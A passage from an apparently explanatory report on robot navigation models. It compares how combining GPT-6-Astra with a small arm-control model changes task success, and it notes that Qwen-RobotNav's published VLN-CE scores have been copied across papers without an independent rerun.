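A robot could also combine the two kinds of model, as the Qwen team does with its planner. In the October study's tests with a robot arm, success depended on how the models were combined. A small arm-control model succeeded on 6.9% of tasks by itself and on 5.8% when GPT-6-Astra only set its sub-goals. Success rose to 25.8% when GPT-6-Astra checked the small model's proposed movements, four at a time, and could change them, which used about 2.8 million tokens per task. The Qwen planner mostly just sends a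 sub-goal and receives a report after the robot has moved. That worked well for answering questions about buildings, so the arm result may not carry over, but letting the planner check a path before the robot follows it would be worth trying.

### Copied scores and missing reruns

No outside group appears to have rerun Qwen-RobotNav on VLN-CE as of early December 2026. Its scores appear in many tables, including 76.5% on RxR in five papers, but they all seem to come from the Qwen team's own report. Dai and colleagues name that report as their source, Dao and colleagues say they list published results for other methods, and Mistral's errors are the kind that copying produces. The person-following figures in *See What I Need, Dream What I Want* also match the Qwen report exactly.

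Lei and colleagues ran the model again in their tests on questions about buildings. But those tests did not use the VLN-CE routes, and several members of the group also worked on Qwen-RobotNav.

Other groups can rerun models whose developers have released the weights. *DeepInsight II* (2026) describes a shared test system that ran the released versions of StreamVLN, RynnBrain-Nav and JanusVLN on the full R2R and English RxR sets, with the same camera arrangement and a limit of 500 steps. Qwen-RobotNav is not among them, perhaps because it is unclear whether outsiders can download it.

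There is no particular sign that the Qwen team's scores are wrong. A rerun would mainly supply details that the report leaves out, such as the visual settings, the software that turns waypoints into movements, and how much the score varies between runs. Running Qwen-RobotNav on the same 100 routes as GPT-6-Astra would also allow a much sharper comparison, because both models would face the same easy and hard cases and researchers could count the routes on which only one succeeded. Each route takes a few minutes of simulated walking, so this would be a small job for anyone who has the weights.
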